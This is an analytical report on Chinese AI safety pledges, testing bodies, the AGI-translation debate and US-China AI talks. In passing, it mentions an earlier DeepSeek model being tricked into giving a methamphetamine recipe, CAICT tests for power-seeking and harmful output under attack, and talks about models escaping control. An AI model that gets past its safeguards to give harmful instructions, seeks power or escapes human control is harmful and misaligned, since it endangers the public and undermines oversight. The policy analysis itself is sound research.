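CAICT announced that the revision had added the prevention of frontier risks. The sixth commitment now includes assessing how people might misuse AI "in frontier fields" and preventing misuse in high-risk situations. But the drafters also removed the sentence about bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", which was the pledge's only reference to uncontrollable AI. An analyst who compared the versions could report more attention to misuse, but would also have to report that deletion.

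### Singer's "surprising consensus"

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, wrote of "a surprising consensus among leading AI developers in both countries" on the need for safeguards. His article appeared in late January, a week after DeepSeek released R1. He compared the Chinese pledge with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. Some of the wording in the two documents was identical, and Singer thought the Chinese drafters had probably been directly inspired by the Seoul commitments.

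The table is based on his comparison, the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the UK government's press release on the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

| Subject | Chinese pledge, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Each company sets "realistic safety risk baselines" | Each company sets red lines for severe risks and plans what to do if a model reaches them |
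| Stopping | No promise | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't sufficiently reduce |
| Testing | Red-team models before release or update | Red-team models for severe threats |
| Publication | Safety measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks | A safety framework for severe risks, plus capabilities and limitations |
| Open-source models | "Appropriate safety measures" | No specific promise |
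| Data and infrastructure | Detailed promises | Less detail |

Singer himself pointed out the most important difference, which is in the first two rows. He suggested that red lines might look too restrictive to a government that wanted to encourage AI. So the convergence he described was mostly about testing, transparency and internal organisation. Readers who remembered only the "consensus" could easily have assumed that Chinese companies had also agreed on when to stop.

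A pledge like this is easy to sign because it has no deadline, inspector or penalty. Singer argued that the promises still carried weight because the industry ministry backed them, and that an earlier pledge from the same alliance had helped prepare China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. That makes the text more useful for guessing what regulators may do next than for learning what the developers believe, since a company might sign mainly to please the ministry.

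Singer also hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the summit (MLex, 2025), but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

### Colville's reply

Alex Colville answered Singer in the China Media Project article that urged caution about assuming shared fears. His main evidence was the generative AI standard, which lists violations of "core socialist values" first among its 31 risks. He found that ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to the standard, as had two scientists who had co-written an AI safety paper with Singer and Sheehan. Colville concluded that the standard was probably a fair reflection of what "AI safety and security" primarily meant in the pledge, and that political security came first.

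The overlap shows that most signatories knew the official requirements well and had helped shape them. But companies have a reason to help write a standard that regulators will apply to their products, whatever they mean by 安全 elsewhere. An engineer at Alibaba could regard political filtering as a condition of entering the market and the detection of corrupted data as a separate technical job. The pledge describes that kind of technical work in some detail and leaves out political filtering. Even the standard's question bank covers discrimination at least as heavily as politics.

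A set of sample questions gave Colville better evidence of what political testing involves. One of the bodies behind the standard helped write the set, which its publishers marketed as a supplement. Some questions test whether a model treats human rights advocacy as a threat to state power. Others present academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism". Colville was right that many people outside China would find such a test of "safety" alarming. But the questions cover only one part of what companies do before launching a chatbot, and he didn't show how many of the 17 companies used them.

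Colville also broadened Singer's claim. Singer had found a "strong similarity" between two documents, but Colville described a similarity between how the Chinese and international AI communities think about catastrophic risk.

### Three chatbots and a few questions

Colville then questioned Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 in English, asking whether they could "recommend any Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs". GLM and R1 offered no programmes and said the government was working hard to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Qwen3 suggested some, but promoted government-sponsored ones and advised appreciating Uyghur culture within the limits of "national unity and social harmony". On another question from the sample set, GLM answered that "there is no such thing as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan".

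These answers are good evidence of content control. Colville used R1 through OpenRouter, an outside service, so the restriction was probably in the model rather than in a filter on DeepSeek's website. All the questions were in English, which means foreign users can run into the same restrictions as people in China.

He reported only a few answers, though, and chatbots often give different answers to the same question. Qwen3 also behaved differently from the other two. A larger test would repeat each question many times and include Western models for comparison.

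More repetitions would still not show whether the companies ignore frontier risk, because none of the questions was about it. Testing that would require asking the models for help with a pathogen or a cyberattack and checking how easily a determined user could get around a refusal. Singer mentions that an earlier DeepSeek model was easy to trick and reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine, which is a small piece of evidence of this kind. It suggests weak safeguards, but these can result from a lack of skill or time as well as a lack of concern.

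CAICT, which helped organise the pledge, has tested models from the same three developers for 安全. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes July 2025 tests of the safety/security of models that write code, covering nine Qwen models, four GLM models and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of the 15 as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". In another test, CAICT and Ant Group found that 6 per cent of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new "content security risk". The R1 finding fits Colville's reading, but the coding results don't, even though CAICT used the word 安全 for both.

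The internet regulator also mixes the subjects. In an account of its 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, which the law firm Merits & Tree (2026) reprinted, it praised Alibaba for keyword blocking, Zhipu for building a content review model, and MiniMax for stopping users who tried to write viruses and phishing software.

Work on frontier risk goes on alongside these checks, much of it outside the companies. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* counted more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations and found that at least three government-backed institutes had published tests for frontier risks. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, which did not sign the pledge, joined Concordia AI in publishing a framework for managing such risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The lab used testing software from the British government's institute. Colville's evidence supports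 the claim that a chatbot must pass political tests to operate legally in China, but not the further conclusion that Chinese institutions use 安全 only in this political sense.

### Who has kept the promises

The Seoul commitments are easier to check than the Chinese pledge, because each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Later in 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance worldwide was "patchy".

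Compliance has been patchy. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, showed in December 2025 that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks. The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had not. Neither had France's Mistral, the American company Inflection AI or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on devices. So none of the Chinese signatories had complied, compared with 12 of the other 17. The comparison is rough with only three Chinese companies, but the difference is large.

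Sources conflict on whether Zhipu, which now also calls itself Z.ai, has published its framework. A November 2025 table in the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists it as published. In December, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that Zhipu had said it was developing a plan for existential risk. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists the framework as unpublished. METR's list is consistent with this, so the November entry was probably a mistake.

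The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies for the 2026 index. Zhipu and Alibaba received a D-minus overall, while DeepSeek, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI failed. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. The index attributes the three Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulations rather than to their own leadership on safety, and criticises them for leaving existential risk to the government. It also credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour people did not intend.

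The Seoul promise also involves more than publishing a framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a red line. This is evidence against any claim that Western companies keep their safety promises while Chinese ones break them.

Compliance with the December 2024 pledge is harder to judge. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments in July 2025. But research institutions presented that version, and the text Secrss printed doesn't list any companies. CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put the new version into practice through disclosure and testing. DeepSeek and other companies reportedly described that month how they had carried out the original pledge. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak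 evidence that it had changed its mind, though companies' accounts of their own work are also weak evidence of compliance.

CAICT's tests could provide a better check. In 2026 it invited companies to register models for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The new round includes tests of AI agents, smartphones and coding systems. But participation is voluntary, and ChinAI found that most of the results in CAICT's November 2025 report were anonymous. For example, one "domestic reasoning large model" produced far more harmful content under attack, but outsiders can't tell which signatory, if any, developed it.

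Some Chinese scholars want stronger proof of safety. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, observed that a safety pledge without outside verification, even a sincere one, does little to reassure Washington. Dong, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was also suspicious of American safety standards because they can protect American companies and justify export controls. The article proposes continuous tests that independent parties can repeat, using methods that both sides design together.

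### Two names for one institute

The institute that appeared in Paris in February 2025 is called 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 in Chinese, literally the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Its own English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA.

The Chinese name puts development first, like the official slogans that pair development with 安全. A Chinese ministry official would see a research network whose interest in 安全 does not threaten growth. The English name starts with safety and makes the body sound like a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. It also leaves out "research". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests that the reversed order may be a way to stress safety abroad while keeping development the main focus at home.

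Their explanation is plausible, but the English name has varied. In September 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This name put development before safety even though his audience was foreign. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who became the institute's main public advocate, put safety first in an English newspaper article but also used the word "Network". Singer and colleagues think "Association" may have been chosen to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies.

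The document that the institute shared at its launch has similar differences between languages:

| Subject | English version | Chinese version, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| What countries want to cooperate on | "AI safety and governance" | AI development and 安全 governance |
| What they should combat together | "The manipulation of public opinion and disinformation" | Making and spreading false information |
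| AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks | Set "early warning thresholds" | Give early warning |

The first difference follows the same pattern as the names, since development appears only in the Chinese. The third matters more for policy and makes the English proposal firmer, because a government could check the English version's threshold, whereas the Chinese version's general call for early warning leaves open when anyone should act. Both versions mention catastrophic and existential risks, however, so the institute did not use those words only for foreign readers.

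Western governments also choose such names with care. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that would be hard to show in Chinese with 安全 alone, because the word means both "safety" and "security".

### What the institute can do

Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents. They trace the institute to a small group of Chinese scientists who began in the late 2010s to worry about catastrophic risks. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit in England that China attended, and some Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists publicly welcomed the idea. Rival groups then seem to have competed for the role. New organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and several websites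 claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

The result was a coalition, so the government did not have to choose a single winner. Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which had done little international work on AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the development side. They may underrate the center's interest in AI safety, since two months after the launch it published the study that classified loss of control as an ethical risk.

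In June 2025, China's institute appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. It used an address and telephone number at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes from existing organisations, so that structure alone doesn't show that Beijing was less serious. The lack of money and staff is better evidence of that.

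The institute's main purpose was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. It did not test models itself or impose requirements on Chinese developers. Fu said it had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, later confirmed this. Singer and colleagues judged that the support probably came mostly from a wish to take part in global governance. They also believed several of the experts involved were sincerely worried. Andrew Yao had told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated".

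The three analysts named the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July as an early test of the institute's influence at home. The institute hosted a session there with Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The director of a centre under the planning commission gave a speech, and CAICT presented the revised pledge on behalf of the institute's members. The institute was now doing more than running a website, but its activity was still mostly talk. After the conference, the same analysts concluded in AI Frontiers that it had so far done little of substance about global-scale risks.

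In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. American researchers may now hesitate to share technical work with a coalition that includes the academy, although the listing does not forbid conversation.

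## The race to general AI: the 2017 plan, a US commission and a disputed term

American restrictions on Chinese laboratories are easier to justify if China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Much of the evidence for such a race comes from Chinese plans and readouts, but the term in them that is usually translated as "AGI", 通用人工智能, can also have a more ordinary meaning. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended that the US race to AGI, with almost no evidence about China's intentions. A better case appeared in 2025, but it also relies on debatable translations.

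### An ambition mistaken for an achievement

The State Council's 2017 AI plan, which also promoted AI as a tool of social governance, said that China's AI theories, technologies and applications should reach world-leading levels by 2030, making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation. Many prominent people in the West called the plan a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that convinced Americans in 1957 that they had fallen behind. The comparison was poor because Sputnik was already in orbit, while the plan described what officials hoped to achieve over the next 13 years.

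Ding made this objection in 2023, when he said that many Western observers had assumed China led in AI because its government had made AI a priority. He thought they made the same mistake whenever a Chinese laboratory announced a large model. Wu Dao 2.0 had caused great excitement, but its developers published no paper and gave the public no access, and people soon stopped talking about it. By his measure, Chinese laboratories took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. He blamed commercial targets, which left researchers at Alibaba and Tencent little room to experiment. In 26 models from Chinese laboratories, he found no sign of the training on human feedback that made ChatGPT more useful and less offensive than GPT-3.

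Ding's description of Chinese models is now out of date. DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first model of this type, a much shorter delay than the one Ding measured. He also said that Chinese companies could not use open-source methods to spread AI faster, but by September 2025 Alibaba planned to make its Qwen models an open "Android for the AI era".

China could be catching up without being in the lead. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Bessent is not a neutral judge, but his remarks suggest that Washington took Chinese models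 seriously and still thought American ones were better.

Ding's point that a plan is not a capability doesn't depend on how good Chinese models are. But an analyst who quoted his 2023 assessment in 2026 as a description of Chinese AI would make a mistake similar to the one he criticised, by using an old text as evidence of present ability.

Ding also argued that China was better at inventing technologies than at spreading them through the economy. About 100 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 400 in the United States, so China might lack the engineers to adapt models for ordinary businesses. R1 leaves this argument largely untested, because a first-rate model from one company does not show whether China can spread the technology through its economy.

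### Two meanings of 通用人工智能

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science and technology at CSET, consider the meaning of the term settled. They told Kuo in an interview for The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use 通用人工智能 and "AGI" interchangeably. Many put the English abbreviation in brackets after the Chinese. The history of the term supports them, since Pei Wang proposed it as a name for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misunderstand "GAI".

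The other possible translation is "general-purpose AI". 通用 describes something with many uses, as opposed to 专用, "special-purpose". In June 2025, for example, the industry ministry told officials to plan for both 通用大模型, "general large models", and 行业专用大模型, "industry-specific large models". The first phrase clearly doesn't mean models with human-level intelligence. A policy document on 通用人工智能 could similarly be about systems such as ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of work but don't match the full range of human abilities.

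The choice of translation affects the meaning of the readout from a Politburo meeting on 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. In it, the Politburo told officials to "attach importance to the development of" 通用人工智能 (要重视通用人工智能发展), while encouraging innovation and guarding against risks. If the term meant AGI, China's top leaders had endorsed OpenAI's goal. If it meant general-purpose AI, they had asked officials to support the kind of chatbot Baidu had already launched. The grammar fits both readings, because officials can promote the development of something whether or not it exists yet.

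Officials' next steps are better evidence of what the term means. In May 2023 the city of Beijing published measures to promote 通用人工智能, described in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) by Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. The measures covered shared computing power, open training data and research on large models, and called for using the technology in medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Most of this fits "general-purpose AI", because a city can plan hospital uses much more easily for an existing type of model than for a machine that nobody has built.

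One of the measures, however, does suggest AGI. It calls for 探索通用人工智能新路径, which Johnson translates as "exploring new paths toward AGI", through robots and brain-inspired systems, both typical interests of researchers who want to reproduce human intelligence. But the Chinese has no word for "toward", and the phrase could also be translated as "exploring new approaches to general-purpose AI".

The Politburo most likely had systems like ChatGPT in mind, though its staff may not have separated the two meanings. An official definition, an explanation by the people who drafted the readout, or "AGI" in brackets in a related central document would be strong evidence of the intended meaning. Hannas and Chang's finding would be more useful if it distinguished scientific papers from Party and government texts. Computer scientists may well use the two terms interchangeably, but their usage is weak evidence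 of what Party staff mean in a readout on economic policy.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. Its top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

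The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's report for evidence that China was trying to build AGI and described the result in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommended an American race. It described China's wish to lead the world in AI and to protect its industry from American restrictions, but neither amounts to an attempt to build AGI. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

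Lovely also found technical mistakes in the report. It referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. These mistakes are embarrassing but have no bearing on what China intends. The report's definition of AGI is a serious fault in a recommendation to Congress. It covered systems "as good as or better than" humans but also required them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so it is unclear what would have counted as success for the proposed programme.

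Some of Lovely's own evidence about China was also weak. The 2017 plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry in 2030, which Lovely converted to about US$190 billion in current dollars. Because a market forecast put China's AI industry at US$155 billion by 2030, Lovely concluded that the plan aimed for normal industrial growth and not a revolutionary technology. But a government can set a modest sales target and still pursue very ambitious research. Lovely also quoted Sheehan's enthusiastic first reaction to the 2024 plenum, but Sheehan soon qualified it.

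Still, Lovely claimed only that the commission hadn't supported its case, and that criticism holds. Lovely explicitly left open whether China was rushing to build AGI. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

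Lovely added to the article a comment from the writer Gwern, who relayed what Steve Hsu had heard from investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu found no interest there in an AI arms race. He thought nobody would spend a billion dollars on training one model without explicit support from the top, and that people expected to let the Americans go first and then catch up cheaply. Hsu had spent years telling Americans how strong Chinese technology was, so he had no obvious reason to play down a race, but his account rests on impressions from one trip. R1, released a few months later, fits a plan to catch up cheaply, though it would also fit an early stage of a race.

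Gwern also asked what the United States would do if it won the race. China would then know that AGI was possible and might start the crash programme it had not bothered with before. This is an argument against racing even for someone who believes that China wants AGI.

### The best case that China is pursuing AGI

Johnson provided much of the evidence that the commission left out. He argues that AGI has become a "top-priority project" in the Party's technology planning. By his account, the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products.

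His best evidence is about institutions. In 2020 the city of Beijing, with the science and education ministries, set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence under the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu. Its task is to develop "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is AGI on almost any definition. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai invited work on several approaches to 通用人工智能, including robots and brain-inspired systems. That September the head of Alibaba called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, which would go beyond human abilities.

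Johnson also has a good answer to people who think Chinese policy is too practical to aim at AGI. He argues that practical applications and AGI research support each other, because products already in use earn money and political backing that can help sustain more ambitious research. If he is right, a government document about AI in factories is not evidence against an interest in AGI.

The evidence from central policy is weaker, and some of it depends on how Johnson reads individual phrases. He translates the 2017 plan's phrase 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Two pages later he writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of using the term 通用人工智能, although the phrase he quoted contains it. The phrase may mean mathematical theories of AGI, or general mathematical models for AI. Either way, it names a research topic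 and doesn't set a goal of building anything.

He also cites the plan's call for AI with 强泛化能力, "strong generalization capabilities", as an early reference to general intelligence. In machine learning, generalisation (泛化) usually means that a system works on examples it did not see during training. A program that recognises tumours in scans from a new hospital generalises well in this sense without being AGI.

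Johnson says that the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 tied AGI to national targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The phrases he quotes mention agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises", but not 通用人工智能 (AGI). The numerical targets are for adoption, with use of new smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet both targets without AGI, and building AGI without releasing it would not help meet either.

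Johnson describes the April 2025 Politburo session as Xi's "tacit endorsement" of AGI. The session's readout urged officials to 占领先机、赢得优势, which Johnson translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". 先机 means an early opportunity or a head start, and the Chinese phrase has no word for "decisive".

Johnson shows that parts of the Chinese state pay for research into AGI and that leading companies want to build it. He doesn't show that the Party has made AGI one of its highest priorities, and he gives no budget or deadline for it. An American planner could reply that a secret programme would not appear in published documents, and that R1 showed how quickly a Chinese company can catch up. That is a reason to prepare for a possible race, but it can't support a claim that China is racing, because the same argument would apply if there were no evidence at all.

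### RAND's charge of hawkish translation

In October 2025 RAND, a think tank that has long advised the US military, published a report on how to make relations with China less dangerous. In it, Michael Mazarr, Amanda Kerrigan and Benjamin Lenain accused prominent China specialists of taking Chinese sources out of context and choosing English words that were harsher than the originals. Pearls and Irritations' *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*, an article republished from the South China Morning Post, names four of these specialists, all of whom read Chinese: Rush Doshi, who worked on Joe Biden's National Security Council; Matt Pottinger, who worked on Donald Trump's; Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister; and Nadège Rolland, a former adviser to the French defence ministry.

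In a 2021 book, Doshi had translated xianshouqi (先手棋) as "offensive moves" and used the phrase as evidence that Beijing's strategy had become more assertive. RAND preferred "taking the initiative". The phrase comes from board games such as Go, where a player with 先手 makes moves that the opponent has to answer. RAND's translation is probably better because such a move need not be an attack, though it is more forceful than "taking the initiative" suggests.

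The example from Pottinger is less convincing. In a 2012 speech, Xi described China's contradictions with Western countries as feichang jianrui, "very sharp". A 2022 article by Pottinger and two co-authors cited a Chinese military textbook that, by their account, explained the phrase as meaning violent. RAND replied that Xi was talking about ideological tension and that "acute" or "pointed" would be a better translation. RAND may well be right about what Xi meant. But if the textbook did explain his words as meaning violent, it would still be evidence of how some Chinese officers understood him, regardless of the best translation.

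Neither example is about AI, but the dispute affects how people read texts on it. CSIS examined an earlier case. A 2020 State Department report quoted a speech by Xi about a future in which China would "win the initiative and have the dominant position", and used the line to support its conclusion that China seeks global hegemony. The Chinese behind "have the dominant position" is 赢得优势. The same four characters appear in Xi's 2025 remarks on AI, where Johnson translates them as "win the advantage". Someone who read only the English would not know that the phrase was the same, and would probably find the State Department's version more alarming.

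Translations can also be too mild. In January 2025 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told his American counterpart hao zi wei zhi, which as a warning means roughly "behave yourself or face the consequences". The official English statement translated this as "I hope you will act accordingly". An analyst who corrected only the overly harsh translations would therefore still end up with a distorted picture.

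RAND promoted *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) in its newsletter, *How to Stabilize the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025), on 16 October, but later withdrew the report. In July 2026 RAND's page for the report still said only that it had been "withdrawn for further review". An opinion article in The Wire says RAND withdrew it within a couple of days of publication, but the South China Morning Post's article of 27 October does not mention a withdrawal. None of the four specialists seems to have published a reply.

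The withdrawal doesn't show that the criticisms of the translations were wrong, since RAND has not said what it is reviewing. The report also contained more controversial material, such as advice that the United States accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. In a copy still in circulation, *Stabilizing US China Rivalry* defends the Cold War policy of détente as a way to limit a contest without ending it. Milder translations supported its case that agreements with Beijing were possible, just as harsher ones helped people who thought such agreements pointless. Readers can check the translations of individual phrases without trusting either side.

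### One dialogue with two names

In September 2026 Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold talks on AI. The table compares the two governments' accounts, based on Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
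| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Choice of term | The leaders agreed to say "SI" instead of "AI" | Uses "AI" |

The substance is nearly identical, so the names are a poor guide to what the governments agreed. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, but it is also the Trump administration's preferred word for AI in general. A Chinese analyst who took the American name literally might wrongly conclude that Washington wanted to discuss only hypothetical machines. An American might misread the White House's statement as evidence that Beijing now expects superintelligence, although the Chinese name, 中美人工智能对话, contains only the ordinary word for AI.

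On 24 September, the day before the White House announcement, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had already held their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Their chief trade negotiators, Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, led it, so the dialogue began as part of economic diplomacy rather than as a meeting of AI safety specialists.

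Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested topics for the next round of China-US talks on AI. It proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as a "major risk" (重大风险) and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. It also proposed that they decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report one. The article mentions models that escape, which is much closer to frontier risk than anything in the 2024 plenum clause. But it is a commentary, so it does not commit the Chinese government to that agenda.

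Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the accounts of that meeting differed more. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" by itself. China's account was broader. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's "safety risks" and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That sentence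 doesn't mention weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version of what is apparently the same remark, which has "security risks" instead.

CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that by 20 November China had published its summary of the meeting and the White House had not, so the military agreement then rested on Bessent's description. He did not say what makes an action "major", which leaves room for AI to act alone in smaller operations. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump also said both leaders wanted regulations. Before the September summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi's own words that week were about managing AI and keeping it under human control.

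The competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries, and two Chinese ministries objected. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the two governments, having agreed to discuss AI's risks, should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

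## Evidence that would test a reading

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a Chinese AI company takes frontier risk seriously, meaning it would hold back a profitable model that failed a test for dangerous abilities. All the numbers in this example are invented. The analyst starts with a 30 per cent estimate that the company is serious, and so would expect 300 out of 1,000 companies like it to be serious.

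The company then signs a safety pledge. If 90 per cent of serious companies and 70 per cent of the others sign, the signatories will be 270 serious companies and 490 others. The analyst's belief should rise from 30 per cent to 270 out of 760, or about 36 per cent. Publishing tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, is much harder to do for show. If 40 per cent of serious companies and only 5 per cent of the others publish such tests, the publishers will be 120 serious companies and 35 others, and the analyst's belief should rise from 30 per cent to about 77 per cent.

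| Evidence (invented numbers) | Rate among serious companies | Rate among others | Belief if the company does it | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a pledge | 90% | 70% | 36% | 13% |
| Publishes dangerous-capability tests | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |

This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is about 1.3 for the pledge and 8 for the tests. In this example, the analyst learns more from a company's refusal to sign than from its signature, because nearly all serious companies sign. If a company doesn't publish tests, the analyst's belief that it is serious falls only to 21 per cent, because most serious companies don't publish them either.

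The result depends heavily on the guesses. If 20 per cent of the other companies also published tests, perhaps to impress foreign customers, publication would raise the analyst's belief only to 46 per cent. The analyst also can't simply add up pieces of evidence. If one ministry organised two pledges and the same companies signed both, the second signature would add no new evidence.

Analysts can test readings of official language in the same way. Xi Jinping would be likely to speak of "unprecedented risks" if he feared an AI catastrophe, but also if he mainly wanted China to help write international rules, so the phrase hardly favours one reading over the other. Nobody has measured the real rates for companies or speeches, but the arithmetic still shows why analysts should look for evidence that would be rare if the reading were false.

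### Returning to the same tests

Keeping a safety test up to date takes more staff and money than announcing one. In 2025, Ding revisited three Chinese safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models, to see what had happened to them since 2023 and 2024.

ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reports that two Chinese safety benchmarks had barely changed. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group, had last updated its safety benchmark in January 2024, although it updated its other benchmarks about once a week. The FLAMES developers had last updated their code page in December 2023, a month after releasing the benchmark. CAICT, by contrast, published new results every quarter, but its tests seemed to have narrowed. The first set, in April 2024, covered subjects such as a model's "appeal for power", while the results for early 2025 covered only hallucination, or false statements that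 a model presents as fact.

In a 2026 issue of ChinAI, Ding withdrew his claim that the scope of CAICT's testing had shrunk. He wrote that he had missed its coding tests, whose results came out in July 2025, at about the time of his review. CAICT's 2026 programme is broader still, with five categories that range from models to infrastructure. The correction shows that CAICT had not narrowed its tests to hallucination alone, but it doesn't show that CAICT still tests whether models seek power.

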